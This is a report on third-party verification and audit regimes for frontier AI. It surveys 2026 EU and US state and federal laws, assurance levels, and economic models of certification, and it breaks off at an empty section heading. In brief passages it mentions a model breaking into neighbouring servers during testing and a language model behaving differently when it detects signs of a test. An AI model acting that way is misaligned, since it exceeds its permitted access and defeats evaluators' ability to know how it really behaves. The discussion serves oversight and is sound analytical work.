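# Verification regimes for AI systems and their effect on safe deployment

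## What verification means and how its effect on deployment can be measured

A verification regime for AI is a standing arrangement under which someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims about a system's safety, with consequences for how people may use the system. Such arrangements are common outside AI. Accountants examine company books, and laboratories test consumer products before shops sell them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than many company accounts and consumer products, although they already inform decisions that affect billions of people. Most outside assessors of AI, they write, rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees,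 and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require checks on AI systems. Supporters expect these checks to keep dangerous systems out of use and to let cautious buyers adopt good ones. Critics expect delays and paperwork to hold back harmless systems. Both could be right about different regimes, so it helps to settle first what counts as a check and how to measure its effects.

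### Verification, evaluation, audit and assurance

Verification is checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An outsider with the right logs could confirm or refute the claim "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release, and nobody altered it afterwards." Evaluation is broader and covers any measurement or analysis of an AI system or the organisation that runs it, such as a benchmark score or a round of interviews about how a company decides to release a model. An evaluation does not have to test a claim. For example, a tester may discover that a model breaks into neighbouring servers in some fraction of runs when nobody had promised that it would not.

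An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination, by a qualified party, of whether claims are accurate or whether an organisation meets a standard. In practice it combines verification and evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues include both in their definition of frontier AI auditing. Under that definition, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. ("Frontier" here means models no more than about a year behind the state of the art.) Assurance is the degree of confidence an audit gives its reader. It depends on how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on the company's word, so two reports with identically worded verdicts can deserve very different degrees of confidence.

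People confuse these terms, which causes problems. A company can prove that it followed its own safety policy exactly, but this doesn't establish safety if the policy requires too little. An accurate evaluation of a model can also be misleading about the product built around it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions that come from treating a part as the whole. They want auditors to examine companies as well as models, because risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and because a model can do harm even if the company never offers it to outside users.

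### Verified trust

The best-known slogan for verification is "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb that the writer Suzanne Massie taught Ronald Reagan in the 1980s. Reagan used it so often in talks with the Soviet Union that Mikhail Gorbachev complained about it when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and a protocol gave each side the right to inspect the other. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspections continued until May 2001.

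After the inspections ended, each side relied on notifications and its own technical means, such as satellites. American officials later accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile from 2008 onwards, which Russia denied. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile to foreign military attachés. The United States had already turned down a similar offer because looking at a parked missile would not show how far it could fly. The treaty ended seven months after the display. We can't conclude that continued inspections would have saved it, since both governments also resented that China was not part of it. But the dispute over the display shows how a checker can be given access that does not bear on the claim. AI developers can make similar offers, such as a polished demonstration when the doubt is about what a model does on its thousandth unsupervised task.

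Reagan's slogan leaves open what the trust is for. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, has long objected to the complaint that society needs more trust, because more trust in swindlers would make things worse. In her view, trust is worth having only when people place it in the trustworthy, and to do that they need evidence that the other party is competent, honest and reliable. But she also warned that heavy systems of accountability can damage the professional work they oversee.

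Verified trust means relying on a claim or a system to the extent that independent checks support it. A hospital trusts too much if it adopts a diagnostic system on the strength of a brochure, and too little if it refuses one that several competent outsiders have checked for exactly the use it intends, which leaves its patients worse off.

People may need to trust an AI developer's claims or an AI system itself, and the proverb "trust, but verify" has been used in ways that resemble both. Before it became a motto of arms control, it was a Soviet rule for managing people. A leading article in Pravda in 1938 recommended trusting party officials while supervising them, helping them and encouraging their initiative. Reagan applied the phrase to a rival government's statements about its weapons. Trust in a developer's claims resembles Reagan's case, since it depends on whether the company ran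 the tests it reports, used the model it sells, and published the bad results along with the good. Trust in an increasingly autonomous AI system is closer to the older use, because someone has to decide how much an agent may do before a person looks at its work.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is a public example of the latter. It describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the present period of AI development, reasoning that training is imperfect and may leave a model with mistaken values that nobody has noticed. Anthropic also says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. These are statements of intent. An auditor with access to training records could verify Anthropic's claim that it trains its models on the document, but establishing whether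 a particular Claude model behaves accordingly requires evaluating the model and recording its conduct in use. This is harder because a language model, unlike a missile under inspection, may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

### The parts of a regime

The INF Treaty also shows the parts of a verification regime. Each side claimed to have given up a class of missile, and the treaty's two range limits set a standard for checking that claim. The inspectors were independent of the side they checked because they worked for the rival government, and they had access through inspections that ran for thirteen years. The treaty also provided for a consequence, since either party could withdraw on six months' notice. The last part is publication, which lets people who rely on the result learn of it. Two governments with their own inspectors can manage without much publication, but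 it matters more for AI because the people who rely on a check are mostly customers, insurers and members of the public, who have no inspectors of their own.

Each part of verification can be weak while the others are strong. For example, an auditor who checks a company's claims has a reason to please the company if it chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

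The paper proposes giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to what the audit is supposed to establish. Because companies fear leaks, it borrows arrangements from other fields, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on company premises. The board and executives would get the full report, as would a regulator in some cases, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Regulators can impose consequences, but so can insurers and government purchasing offices, by refusing to deal with a developer that has no audit.

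Developers constantly change their models and the software around them, so an accurate finding about any part of verification may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to include its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds, with automated monitoring between deep reviews.

### Four levels of assurance

The same paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor takes on trust.

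At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. A reader of such an audit has to assume, for example, that the documents are complete and that nothing important lies outside the part the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose this level as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

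The levels above that, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are aspirations that the paper says are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor at AAL-3 would take still fewer assumptions for granted and would examine the full range of relevant systems, organisational processes and risks. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper recommends that companies, governments and philanthropists fund the research and early pilots.

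So every audit available today relies on some good faith from the audited company, whereas American inspectors in the Soviet Union did not assume it. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are still useful, because much of what goes wrong in companies is error or neglect that nobody is trying to hide. But their reliance on good faith limits what can be concluded from a clean report. The levels describe the strength of an audit's evidence, so a high-assurance audit may still conclude that a system is dangerous.

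### What the law provided by the end of 2026

The table covers the main regimes in force or enacted by December 2026. High-risk uses under the EU AI Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, have their own row because the Act treats them differently from general-purpose models.

| Regime | Who checks | With what access | Can failure stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer first, then the European Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | On request: documents, the model itself, source code | Yes, though mostly after the fact: the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
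| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (duties not yet applicable) | Usually the provider itself; for some products and biometric systems an outside "notified body" | Technical documentation and data; the trained model where necessary | Yes: no sale without a conformity assessment |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Private auditors whom the state designates or registers | Whatever the developer agrees to | No |
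| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor whom the developer retains each year from 2028 | Enough to judge compliance and internal controls | No; civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor; state officials receive what the developer reports | The developer's own disclosures | No; civil penalties |
| White House Accord | An external auditor or evaluator who works with the company, besides an internal team and a board committee | Left to the company and the auditor | No |
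| US federal testing, including the June 2026 order | Federal agencies | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers | Whatever the developer agrees to | No |

Only the European Union has given itself legal power to take a general-purpose model off the market. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate such a model, demand access to it and order its restriction or recall. Developers do not need a licence before release, so the power serves as a deterrent during development and a remedy afterwards. AI systems for high-risk uses must be assessed before release, but providers carry out most of these assessments themselves.

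California's verification law is less strict. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. These auditors may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess if the payment does not depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

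The bill's history shows how much the legal consequence of an audit matters. Under an earlier version, archived in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit, and to seek an easy one. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but is not conclusive. The software industry lobby BSA welcomed the August 2026 amendments, which also removed a planned standards commission, but still called a state framework premature.

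From January 2029, a companion law will bar anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This law's restrictions on auditors also became milder during drafting. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for twelve months after the audit, but the digest of the final version mentions a bar only during the audit. That falls short of the waiting period Brundage and colleagues recommend.

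Illinois is the first American state to require audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Its law otherwise follows California's earlier transparency act, SB 53, and New York's amended RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audit first among Illinois's additions. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict, and must judge whether the developer substantially complies with the Act. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.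 Developers must also regularly give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

The fines are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, these are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and New York's law also excludes private lawsuits, according to Wilson Sonsini. If the Illinois audit changes what developers do, the published report will probably be a bigger reason than the fine.

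The federal arrangements are all voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The outsider assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. The company decides how its controls are intended to operate, so it both makes the claim being checked and sets the standard for checking it. The Accord names no common auditor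 or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, although the signatories plan to meet and agree on standards.

An executive order of June 2026 goes further on access by setting up a framework for the government to vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days instead of 30, and certain operators of critical infrastructure may also get early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell what standard the government applies. In September a group of policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive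 Orders* (2026) treats the AI Responsibility Accord as a turn away from the June order and towards self-policing.

The UK government's AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation do much of the testing. Both work by agreement with developers, and neither has the statutory power to hold back a model. Their findings can change a release only if the people who decide on it find them persuasive.

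### Counting safe and unsafe systems

Measuring whether any of these regimes helps requires a unit to count. A system is safe or unsafe only for a particular use. For example, a model that is safe for drafting letters may be dangerous if it controls a power grid. The unit is therefore a system paired with a use, and every such pair falls into one of four cells.

| | Deployed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
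| **Safe** | The safe range: people get the benefit | A benefit that people forgo |
| **Unsafe** | Harm, or exposure to it | A harm that people avoid |

A verification regime widens the safe range when it moves safe pairs from withheld to deployed, and narrows it when it does the reverse. Taking unsafe pairs out of use is a different benefit and should be counted separately. Checks sometimes approve unsafe systems (false passes) and reject safe ones (false fails).

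A hypothetical example shows why the two counts must be kept separate. Of 100 pairs, 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe. Without a verification regime, people deploy 50 of the safe pairs and 10 of the unsafe ones. A compulsory check is then introduced, which wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe pairs and wrongly approves 20 per cent of unsafe ones.

| | Safe, deployed | Safe, withheld | Unsafe, deployed | Unsafe, withheld |
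|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Check, buyers as cautious as before | 45 | 35 | 2 | 18 |
| Check, buyers deploy 75% of what passes | 54 | 26 | 3 | 17 |

In the middle row, the safe range shrinks by five even though the share of deployed systems that are safe, the usual measure of success, rises from 83 to 96 per cent. In the last row, the check is just as accurate, but the safe range grows by four because buyers adopt systems they had been avoiding once those systems pass. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to have this effect, but this is an empirical claim and not part of the definition.

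The general condition is short. Let *t* be the share of safe pairs that people deploy without the regime, *f* the rate of false fails, and *t′* the share of approved safe pairs that people deploy once the regime exists. The safe range widens when

(1 − *f*) × *t′* > *t*.

With the numbers above, *t* is 62.5 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent, so *t′* has to exceed about 69 per cent. Since *t′* cannot exceed 100 per cent, a compulsory check that rejects one safe system in ten cannot widen the safe range where people already deploy more than 90 per cent of the safe systems on offer, though it can still remove unsafe ones. Widening, if it happens at all, should therefore occur mainly in fields such as medicine or infrastructure, where buyers hold back, and much less among consumer chatbots, which millions of people adopt without consulting anyone.

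Real regimes complicate the arithmetic. Under a voluntary law like California's, a failed audit blocks deployment only if buyers or insurers act on it, so the effect of false fails and the removal of unsafe systems both depend on their response. A pre-release review can delay a system's release but does not block it permanently. A one-month delay takes up a sixth of the useful life of a model that stays current for six months, but the review adds no delay if it runs alongside preparations the developer had to make anyway. Checkers also find faults that developers then repair. The repaired system counts as a new pair, which adds to the safe range if it is safe and people deploy it.

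The cells also differ in how much evidence they leave. Unsafe systems in use produce accidents, lawsuits and incident reports, while a safe system that nobody deployed leaves almost no evidence, and often no one establishes that it was safe. Studies of inspection and approval therefore tend to measure the unsafe row well and the safe row badly, so a regime can look better or worse than it is, depending on which row the investigator could observe.

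## What decision and market models predict

A check can widen the safe range only if it makes people readier to deploy the systems that pass. Decision theory gives a simple account of when it should. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system for a particular use. The system brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *H* if it is unsafe, and turning it down brings neither. If *p* is the probability that the system is safe, the expected value of deploying it is

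*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*,

which is positive when

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

If the possible loss equals the benefit, the hospital needs only a better than even chance that the system is safe. If the loss is ten times the benefit, the probability of safety must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91, and at a hundred times the benefit it must exceed about 0.99. So when a failure would be serious, a sensible buyer will turn down many systems that are probably safe.

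An audit gives the buyer a reason to revise *p*. If auditors pass a share *s* of safe systems and a share *e* of unsafe ones, Bayes' rule puts the probability that a passed system is safe at

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

The audit changes the buyer's decision only if this probability is above the threshold after a pass and below it after a fail.

### The same audit in two markets

Let *B* be 1 and *H* be 10, which makes the threshold 0.91. Suppose auditors pass 90 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. Developers offer 100 systems, and buyers know what share is safe but not which ones.

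| | Safe systems in use | Unsafe systems in use | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 safe, no audit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 of 100 safe, audit | 72 | 2 | 52 |
| 95 of 100 safe, no audit | 95 | 5 | 45 |
| 95 of 100 safe, audit | 85.5 | 0.5 | 80.5 |

If 80 of 100 systems are safe, buyers without an audit deploy none, because the 0.80 probability that a system is safe is below the threshold for deployment. With the audit, 74 systems pass, and 72 of them are safe. A system that passes is safe with probability 0.97, so buyers deploy all 74, and the number of safe systems deployed rises from 0 to 72.

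If 95 of 100 systems are safe, buyers deploy all 100 when there is no audit. With the audit, 86 pass, of which 85.5 are safe on average. Buyers drop the other 14, since a failed system is only 68 per cent likely to be safe. They lose 9.5 in benefits because they deploy 9.5 fewer safe systems. But they also deploy 4.5 fewer unsafe systems, which avoids 45 in losses, so net value rises from 45 to 80.5.

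The audit is worth having in both markets, even though it puts two unsafe systems into use in the first and takes 9.5 safe ones out of use in the second.

The example assumes that buyers bear the whole loss from a failure. If they bear a fifth of it and strangers bear the rest, the buyers' threshold falls to 0.67. Without an audit, they then deploy all 100 systems in the 80-safe market, for a net value to society of −120. An audit narrows the safe range from 80 to 72 but raises net value to 52. So whether an audit widens the safe range in a risky field depends partly on who bears the losses from failures.

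### False assurance

If auditors instead pass 60 per cent of unsafe systems, 84 systems pass in the 80-safe market, 12 of them unsafe. A system that passes then has only a 0.86 probability of being safe, so buyers who understand the audit still deploy nothing. A pass would justify deployment in this market only if auditors passed fewer than 36 per cent of unsafe systems. Buyers who wrongly believe that auditors pass only 10 per cent of unsafe systems will put the probability at 0.97 and deploy all 84. The safe systems add 72 in value and the unsafe ones subtract 120, for a net value of −48, which is worse than with no audit.

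Buyers lose about as much from the opposite mistake. If auditors pass only 10 per cent of unsafe systems but buyers believe they pass 60 per cent, the buyers deploy nothing and forgo a net value of 52.

The weak audit still raises net value in the 95-safe market, from 45 without an audit to 55.5. There, 88.5 systems pass, 3 of them unsafe. But if buyers judge this audit correctly, it doesn't widen the safe range in either market. It can only take some dangerous systems out of use, along with some safe ones.

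Buyers can also overrate an accurate audit if they misjudge who applies for it. When half the applicants are unsafe, one that passes the good auditors' audit has a 0.90 probability of being safe, just under the threshold. The share of unsafe applicants can be this high if the worst developers have the most to gain from a certificate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites the early web company TRUSTe, which sold privacy certificates to websites. Edelman found in 2009 that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

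### The market for lemons

This section has so far assumed a fixed share of safe systems, but in a real market that share depends on whether developers find safety worth its cost. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how buyers' ignorance can drive good products out of a market. In its used-car example, owners know the quality of their cars, while buyers know only the average. Quality is evenly distributed from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so with full information both sides would gain from every sale.

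At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which makes it worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better of the remaining cars leave the market. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out, as well as cheated buyers' losses. He listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that can counteract the problem.

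Brundage and colleagues apply this reasoning to frontier AI. They argue that careful developers spend more on safety, while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money. If audits make the difference visible, careful developers can use it to win contracts, especially from governments and regulated industries. Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to help buyers, since one shared audit can replace separate investigations by many buyers, most of whom lack the expertise to do their own. A buyer that relied on a recognised audit can more easily show later that it took reasonable care. Insurers, some of whom exclude AI harms altogether, would get the data they need to price a policy.

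In the deployment rule, some of these effects raise *p* and others lower the part of *H* that the buyer bears. The first kind is better, because a buyer with better evidence deploys more of the safe systems and fewer of the unsafe ones. Legal protection or cheap insurance lowers the buyer's threshold, which leads to more deployment of both unless the insurer or the court closely examines what the audit found. A rise in adoption after audits begin would therefore not be enough to show that the safe range had widened because of better evidence.

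Unlike the owner of a used car, who knows whether it is a lemon, an AI developer may not know whether its model is safe. Auditors then have to find out whether it is, as well as make public what the developer already knows.

Certification can also change what sellers produce. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), a certifier improves buyers' information, which strengthens sellers' incentive to supply high quality, though they still supply less than they would under full information. In the 80-safe market, an audit that led developers to make 90 systems safe would put 81 safe systems into use instead of 72. But in the 95-safe market, the audit's false fails would still limit the number of safe systems in use to 90.

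### What a certifier gains by revealing little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models what a profit-seeking certifier, such as an audit firm, would choose to tell the public. It finds that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

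In the extreme case, the certificate contains no information. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) restates the logic with a simple example. Sellers differ in how likely their product is to be good, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Buyers who know only the average will pay 1/4. The certifier offers a blank certificate for 1/4. Buyers assume that a seller without one has the worst possible product, so every seller except the very worst buys one. Buyers learn almost nothing, and the certifier takes the entire 1/4 that they pay for the product.

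Celik and Strausz then model a certifier that both draws out what sellers already know and runs tests that produce new information. A monopolist gets sellers to reveal everything they know by offering them a choice of certificates at different prices. But it limits testing even when tests cost nothing to run. Sellers who expect good results gain most from an informative test, so if the certifier sells one to sellers who expect worse results, it has to leave the stronger sellers more of the profit to stop them from choosing that option too. In the paper's example, the total gain from trade is 1/4 with no certifier and 1/3 with the profit-maximising one, while tests that settled every product's quality would raise it to 1/2.

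If the economic model is roughly right, this is a problem for AI, because much of what matters about a frontier AI model is unknown even to its developer. An audit of whether a company followed its own safety policy mostly reveals facts that someone at the company already knows. Searching an AI model for unexpected dangers produces new information, the kind a monopoly certifier undersupplies. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should concentrate on encouraging certifiers to acquire information.

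Regulators often try to improve certifiers' behaviour by restricting how they charge, as California does with its ban on payment by result. After the 2008 financial crisis, American reformers proposed flat fees for credit rating agencies for a similar reason. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier can get around a flat-fee rule by making its certificate coarser, so that weak sellers share a grade with strong ones and find the fee worth paying. The certifier's profits and the efficiency of trade stay the same, but the public learns less.

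The model leaves out corruption, the main thing flat fees are supposed to prevent, so it isn't by itself evidence against California's rule. It also leaves out third parties, who may need to know more about an AI system than a buyer does. This suggests to me that legislators should specify what auditors must publish as well as how they may charge.

Lizzeri shows that replacing a monopoly certifier with competing ones can lead to full disclosure. But such models usually assume that buyers know what each certifier's grades mean. If buyers can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, competition may lead developers to choose the lenient one. Field experiments on who pays the auditor give some evidence of how large this problem is.

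### Approval, withdrawal and liability

The deployment rule treats release as a single decision, but people keep learning about a product after release and can sometimes withdraw it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this in two phases. Before release, a firm pays for tests, and each result changes the estimated probability that the product is good. After release, evidence comes from use, so there are no tests to pay for, but a bad product causes losses.

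A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would use three thresholds for the probability that a product is good. Before release, the planner abandons the product if the probability falls to the lowest threshold and releases it if the probability rises to the highest. The middle threshold is for withdrawing a product already in use. It is below the simple break-even point *H*/(*B* + *H*), because a product that stays in use longer may yet prove to be good. This reasoning fits staged release well, but it fits badly where the harm could be sudden and irreversible, or where nobody can recall the product, as with a model whose weights anyone can download and copy.

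In Henry and colleagues' model, a firm earns the same income whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release immediately, test nothing and never withdraw. They compare three remedies: making the firm pay for harm, letting a regulator order withdrawal, and letting the regulator also require approval before release. The best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm.

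- If the firm collects all or nearly all of the benefit, liability works well, because the firm then faces something close to society's own gains and losses. When it collects the whole benefit, full liability for the harm is enough on its own.
- If a moderate share goes to others, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal at the planner's standards and add just enough liability to stop firms from pursuing too many doubtful products.
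- If a large share goes to others, as with a vaccine, firms already invest too little in testing. Liability would make them abandon promising products even earlier, so the regulator should drop it and make the standards for approval and withdrawal more lenient than the planner's.

Under the last condition, strict rules reduce the range of safe products, and the loss is hard to see because the products disappear before anyone establishes that they are safe. Developers may well claim that AI meets this condition. For that to be true, the benefits to others would have to be large and specific to the product, and an AI company that charges for access collects part of those benefits itself. The model also assumes that everyone sees the test results. Frontier AI developers keep many of theirs private, so a regulator would need some kind of verification before it could apply any of these thresholds.

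Withdrawing a product may be expensive once people depend on it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo and whose side effects become clearer only after they begin. They find conditions under which a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen the decision. A hospital that has rebuilt its procedures around an AI system would be in a similar position, so regulators have to rely more on the check before release for such uses.

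### Models of trust and certification in AI

These models assume that the regulator wants to do a good job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which people copy others who are doing better, to study users, AI developers and regulators together. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement.

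In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. A regulator that enforces is worse off by *c* + *x*(1 − *y*)*v*, where *c* is the cost of enforcement, *x* the share of users who trust AI, *y* the share of developers who build safely and *v* the cost of punishing those who don't. Since this is always a loss, regulators stop enforcing and developers stop building safely, however severe the punishment. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them, and otherwise adopt none.

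Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps only partly. In some simulations, it produces a cycle in which enforcement makes developers behave safely, regulators stop enforcing because they have nobody to catch, and unsafe development returns.

A better solution is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record, so that regulators lose their funding if they don't enforce. If funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, the simulated populations can reach full trust, active enforcement and safe development. If enforcement costs 5, it isn't worthwhile for regulators, and adoption falls. Users then lose mostly AI that was unsafe but still useful to them, so by the four-cell measure the safe range was already small.

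The result depends on users being able to see how well regulators perform. Alalawi and colleagues suggest publishing which evaluations apply to which systems and having evaluators register their planned tests in advance. *Trust or Check?* (2026) uses a similar model of users and developers and defines trust as checking less often. If users stop checking entirely, developers can shift more and more risk onto them. The paper therefore supports a form of verified trust in which checks can become rarer as a record builds up but should never stop.

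Two papers from autumn 2026 model AI certificates directly. In *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a company that deploys an AI system declares the mix of uses it plans, and the certificate covers that mix. The company is tempted to declare an easier mix than the real one, so the certifier penalises it when actual use differs. The paper simulates this in 500 artificial worlds and does not test any actual AI system. The last column below is the difference between the two before it, assuming both are shares of all simulated cases.

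| Weight of the penalty | Truthful declarations | Certified | Certified without support | Certified with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 21.6% | 15.0% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

In the paper's simulation, almost every certificate is worthless when there is no penalty. A moderate penalty removes most of the worthless certificates and more than doubles the number of sound ones. Raising the penalty further mainly reduces the number of sound certificates, and going from 10 to 20 removes hardly any more worthless ones. The numbers depend on the simulation's settings, but they illustrate how a regime can first widen and then narrow the safe range as it becomes stricter. According to the paper, the mechanism fails if the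 company controls how its system's performance is judged.

*Insuring the Fallback* (2026) examines a provider's claim that it has kept enough human skill to step in when its AI fails. Only the provider knows whether this is true. To get a certificate, it has to pledge a payment for every verified failure that its staff don't correct, and an underwriter audits the provider and charges it a premium. Under certain conditions, providers with a real fallback buy the certificate and the others don't. This is a version of Akerlof's guarantee, which moves the risk from buyer to seller. But for some parameter values, the model has another stable outcome in which nobody buys a certificate, so providers might not adopt even a well-designed scheme.

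### Fees, delay and developers who stay out

The worked example treats the audit as free and instant. In the 80-safe market, auditing adds 52 in value per 100 systems, so each audit is worth paying for only if it costs less than about half the benefit of one safe system. In the 95-safe market it adds 35.5, and the limit is about a third of that benefit. A fixed fee is hardest to justify for systems with few users, because their total benefit is small. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always have some cost, even after automation, but argue that buyers would otherwise each pay for their own investigation. That argument is persuasive for a model that thousands of companies use, but much less so for a specialised tool with three customers.

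Suppose an audit delays deployment, and benefits and losses arrive evenly over a system's useful life. In the 95-safe market, the audit leaves people better off as long as it takes up less than 44 per cent of that life, or about five months for a system that stays useful for a year. In the 80-safe market, even a slow audit is better than none, because buyers wouldn't have deployed anything without it. These limits are generous, but regulators may have reasons to exceed them. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom others will judge once they know how the product turned out. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. Policymakers could respond by setting a fixed deadline, or by having the regulator approve sooner and rely on its power to withdraw approval, where withdrawal would work.

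Developers can also refuse to take part. Brundage and colleagues worry that careful developers will then bear the cost of audits while the public remains exposed to the least careful ones. In economic theory, a process called unravelling could lead most developers to disclose voluntarily. If developers know how safe their systems are and can prove it for free, the safest will publish their results. Buyers will then think worse of those who don't publish, so the safest of the remaining developers will publish too, and this continues until only the least safe stay silent.

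*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) reviews two reasons why unravelling fails. Disclosure may be costly, and buyers may be unable to tell a seller who is hiding a bad result from one who has no result. Both apply to AI, where audits are expensive and developers can commission them privately and withhold bad results. Requiring developers to announce an audit before it starts would deal with the second problem.

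Asseyer and Weksler find that more precise certificates can leave the public knowing less. A profit-seeking certifier charges so much for a precise certificate that only some sellers buy it, while a coarser one can reach every seller. They point out that only about half of American municipal bonds carry a detailed credit rating, whereas the simple Energy Star label covers 96 per cent of the US dishwasher market. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* similarly contrasts the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance meets a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives its exact energy use.

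For a voluntary AI regime, this favours a simple pass rather than a detailed grade. But one pass mark can't suit every buyer, since a company that uses a model to draft letters might reasonably accept a 60 per cent chance that it is safe, while a hospital might need 99 per cent. A compulsory regime doesn't have to attract participants, so it can require the detailed grade. Illinois compels its largest developers to take part, but whether those below the revenue threshold will participate remains an open question.

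## Field experiments on inspections, auditors and debriefs

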